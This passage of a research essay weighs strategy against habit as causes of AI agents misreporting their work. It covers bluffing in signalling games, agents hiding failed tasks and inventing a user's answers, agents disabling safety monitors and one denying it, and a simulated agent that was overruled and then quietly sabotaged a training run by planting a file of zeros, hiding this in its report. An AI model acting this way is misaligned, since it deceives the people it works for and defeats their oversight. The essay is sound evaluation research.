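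Arghal and colleagues used the two-number version to calculate how much the bluffing would harm a user. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the model bluffs and responded as well as possible, she would recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs to recover the rest. She would still lose about 48% of the potential gain.

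These calculations use a formula in place of a user and assume that a strategic agent always bluffs in the second round. The results also depend heavily on the agents' ability. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes the reports does worse than she would with no agent, unless at least 64% of the agents are the more able type.

### Models that add their bias to the truth

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as the agent in Crawford and Sobel's game and collected 39,569 responses. They told each model the true number, between 0 and 1, and its bias towards a higher choice, and the model then sent one short message. The models' knowledge is again fixed, and the condition with no bias shows what messages they send when they have nothing to gain.

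With no bias, every model reported the exact number. With a positive bias, the models typically reported the true number plus the bias, such as 0.72 for a true 0.60 and a bias of 0.12. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. Emphasising honesty instead of payoffs in the prompt barely changed how much the messages revealed.

So the models did misreport, and by exactly the amount that would have paid off if the other player had believed them. Eight of the 32 students in Cai and Wang's long session did much the same. But anyone who knows the bias can subtract it, and the researchers' simulated receiver learned to do this from the data. The models gained nothing by exaggerating. On a scale where 1 means that the messages identify which twentieth of the range the number is in and 0 means that they reveal nothing, the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of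 0.12. The most informative equilibrium would give 0.18. (These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its responses.)

The researchers also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium when told how many intervals it has, but not where the boundaries are. At a bias of 0.01, where the theory allows seven distinguishable messages, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages stated one of the seven correct intervals. The researchers' initial analysis had suggested that it sent only two distinguishable messages.

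The mistake was in the decoder, the program that turned each message into the receiver's choice. It took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the true values. That worked when every message was a bare number. Once the models began describing intervals, some messages gave an interval's position in the list, such as 7, and others gave its boundaries, such as 0.51 and 0.74. The decoder put the 7 and the 0.51 on the same scale.

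The corrected decoder treats the message types separately. It converts a stated interval to its midpoint, fits a line only to reported values, and converts each position in the list to the average true value among the messages that name it. With this decoder, GPT-5.5's score at that bias rose from 0.17 to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The researchers also counted how often a message's text stated a correct interval containing the true number, which requires no decoder.

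| Model | Messages stating a correct interval |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% |

The ranges cover the four sizes of bias. All four models in the upper rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They may have derived the boundaries or remembered them, since the formula is standard. To find out which, the researchers told the models to expect two more intervals than any equilibrium can have. Despite this, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the correct intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%.

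None of the models used the intervals without the hint, but this is weak evidence of honesty, because even the models that could be strategically vague had no reason to be. The receiver corrected for whatever the sender did, so vagueness only made the receiver's choices less accurate, which hurt the sender too.

### Why one study found more lost information

The payoffs probably explain most of the difference between the two studies. In the Crawford–Sobel game, a model does best when the choice is slightly higher than the truth warrants, so the choice that benefits it most is different for 0.20 and 0.60. A report that adds the bias to the true value still distinguishes the two cases. In the Confidence Game, the model benefits from getting the fee whether its chance is 15% or 85%, so it has a reason to describe both in the same way. A coding agent whose fix is either approved or not is closer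 to the model in the Confidence Game.

Message format also matters, because an agent that can report only 15% or 85% can't overstate by a little, and its bluff looks identical to an honest report about an easy task. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the model's reports became less informative even on the mathematics questions, where it could report any number.

The prompts also differed. The Confidence Game's prompt explained that strategic agents exist and that their reports may be false. Hasani Balyani's prompts stated the payoffs and asked for a message, without saying whether the other player knew the bias. A model that assumed the other player didn't know would expect a simple overstatement to work.

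The two studies also have no model in common. Testing one model under both sets of payoffs, with the same choice of messages and the same wording, would show how much each difference contributes. On present evidence, models change their reports when the stated payoffs change, even if their knowledge stays the same, and a fee for approval probably damages the reports more than a small constant bias does.

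### Agents that don't admit failure

In ordinary agent work, nobody states a payoff for misreporting. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that the agents couldn't complete as instructed, such as answering a question from a file that their tools couldn't open. The table shows how often the agents finished without telling the user about the problem. The third row includes only cases where the agent also gave an answer that matched the wrong file.

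| Problem | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open the file | 63% | 28%, 98% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76% | 55%, 90% |
| The agent can open only a different file with a similar name | 54% | 3%, 90% |
| The agent has no download tool | 72% | 30%, 98% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 61% | 0%, 83% |

When the file to download didn't exist, the agents made one up in 45% of cases and saved it without indicating that it was invented. The 0% in the last row is GPT-5's result, but GPT-5 concealed the missing download tool 73% of the time.

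Ignorance doesn't explain the cases that Guo's group describes in detail. In one, the agent reported a specific dose for a drug after recording in its log that it had found no dose. Gain within the task doesn't explain much either, because claiming success earned no reward.

Some of the concealment depended on the required answer format. An agent that must choose one of four options, for example, has no obvious place to say that it couldn't read the file. Removing the required format cut the share of failures that went unreported from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Instructions not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the three models still concealed between 25% and 50% of failures.

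Guo and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to produce answers that look complete, and that error messages from tools are too weak a signal to stop them. Habit therefore seems the best explanation for the misreporting. The habit may exist because training rewarded apparent success, so it isn't wholly separate from gain. But an agent that acts from habit won't necessarily respond when the engineer changes the reward for a false report, so audits and penalties may do little until somebody uses them to retrain it.

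The benchmark's problems are deliberate, so its rates don't show how often agents mislead people in normal use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge records of real coding sessions. It defines overselling as overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions (about 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work (about four).

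In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user 16 questions about a design. The tool for asking was broken and returned empty replies, so the agent invented the user's answers and saved them as decisions. The user noticed at once, so any gain to the agent is hard to identify. A tendency to keep the task moving fits the case better than a plan to avoid review.

The difference between the public and internal rates doesn't identify a motive, because the users, tasks and models all differed. The judge also had only the transcript, and omissions are harder to detect than false statements. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes overselling mainly by Anthropic's models. Its author often uses agents for difficult work that is hard to check, and expects this to make the problem more common and more visible. A strategic agent would oversell more when its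 work is hard to check, but an agent that claims success out of habit would also oversell more on this kind of work, because it fails more often on difficult tasks.

### A false denial and a hidden change

A newer model has also made a false statement about its monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work in October. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. It had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app and may have applied that instruction too literally. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't removed it.

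That denial could be a lie to avoid scrutiny, or an error if the agent lost the monitor while copying and didn't notice. OpenAI hasn't determined whether the two agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring, and a single denial isn't enough to tell. It would be more informative to repeat the task with one monitor that restricts the agent and one that doesn't.

A motive is easier to see in a simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company that planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In the simulation's messages, the agent had objected twice and the project leader had overruled it. In one run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and probably restart it, so it decided to interfere subtly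 instead.

The agent found that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without checking it, and put a file of zeros there. The training ran normally but removed nothing. The agent's status report said the job had completed successfully and did not mention the file. The agent admitted the change only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had omitted anything.

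Neither error nor a general habit of claiming success explains this report well, because the agent knew what it had done and disclosure would have defeated its purpose. It had raised its objection openly, then acted alone after the people in charge refused. Gemini made hidden changes in 11 of 20 runs and unauthorised but disclosed changes in another eight. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid a change, and it did so in one of 20 runs. But the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour and refined this one partly against Gemini, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary use.

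### How to test for selective escalation

None of these studies tests whether an agent asks about harmless cases and acts without asking on consequential ones. The Confidence Game pays the same fee for every task, and the models in the Crawford–Sobel game never choose whether to ask. Lynch's simulation contains a consequential decision but no comparable routine decisions.

A direct test could use the agent that earns its reward by closing tickets. The agent would first finish a batch of changes, some routine and others consequential, without knowing how its reports will affect the reward. That way, the incentive couldn't lower the quality of the work, as the game may have done with the mathematics questions. The agent would then see from test results that each doubtful change has about an even chance of working, and would merge or escalate each one.

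The researchers would run two versions. In the first, the clock stops during a review and a rejected change still counts as a closed ticket, so the agent loses nothing by being reviewed. In the second, the clock keeps running. Reviews take minutes for routine changes but days for consequential ones, which are often rejected. The table shows what different agents would do with their doubtful changes.

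| Agent | Routine | Consequential, review is free | Consequential, review is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | escalates | escalates | escalates |
| Poor judge of stakes | escalates | merges | merges |
| Selective | escalates | escalates | merges |

Comparing the last two columns distinguishes strategy from poor judgement. A real agent would be less consistent than this, so the researchers would need many cases. Suppose it escalates 70% of doubtful changes when they are consequential and reviews are costly, and 90% otherwise. With about 95 changes in each of the four combinations of stakes and version, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

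A third version could swap the delays, so that reviews are slow for routine changes and quick for consequential ones. An agent that acts for gain should then start hiding its doubts about the routine changes. If it kept hiding its doubts about the consequential ones, the ticket reward would not explain why.

The source of the motive also matters. If the prompt tells the agent to close as many tickets as possible, the test measures obedience to that instruction, as the Confidence Game largely does. A better test would train one copy of a model with reviews that reduce its reward and another with reviews that don't, then give both the same new tickets without mentioning a reward. This would show whether training had produced a goal or habit that persists without the incentive.

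The result could be misleading if the agent suspects it is being tested. A request to change access to a customer database may look more like a test than a request to reword an error message. An agent that suspects a test might escalate every consequential change in both versions and look honest, although it would act differently in real use. In Lynch's simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It made hidden changes in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion didn't visibly make it more careful. The sample is too small to establish much, and Lynch and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

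The researchers could reduce the problem by replaying real tickets and scattering a few consequential changes among hundreds of routine ones. They could also measure suspicion separately for each kind of change, using the agent's written reasoning and questions asked after it decides. If the agent were much more suspicious of consequential changes, a high escalation rate for those changes would be weak evidence. Researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by checking records of real work for changes that turned out to matter. But those records don't show what the agent does when review has no downside for it, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a selective agent from one that judges stakes poorly.
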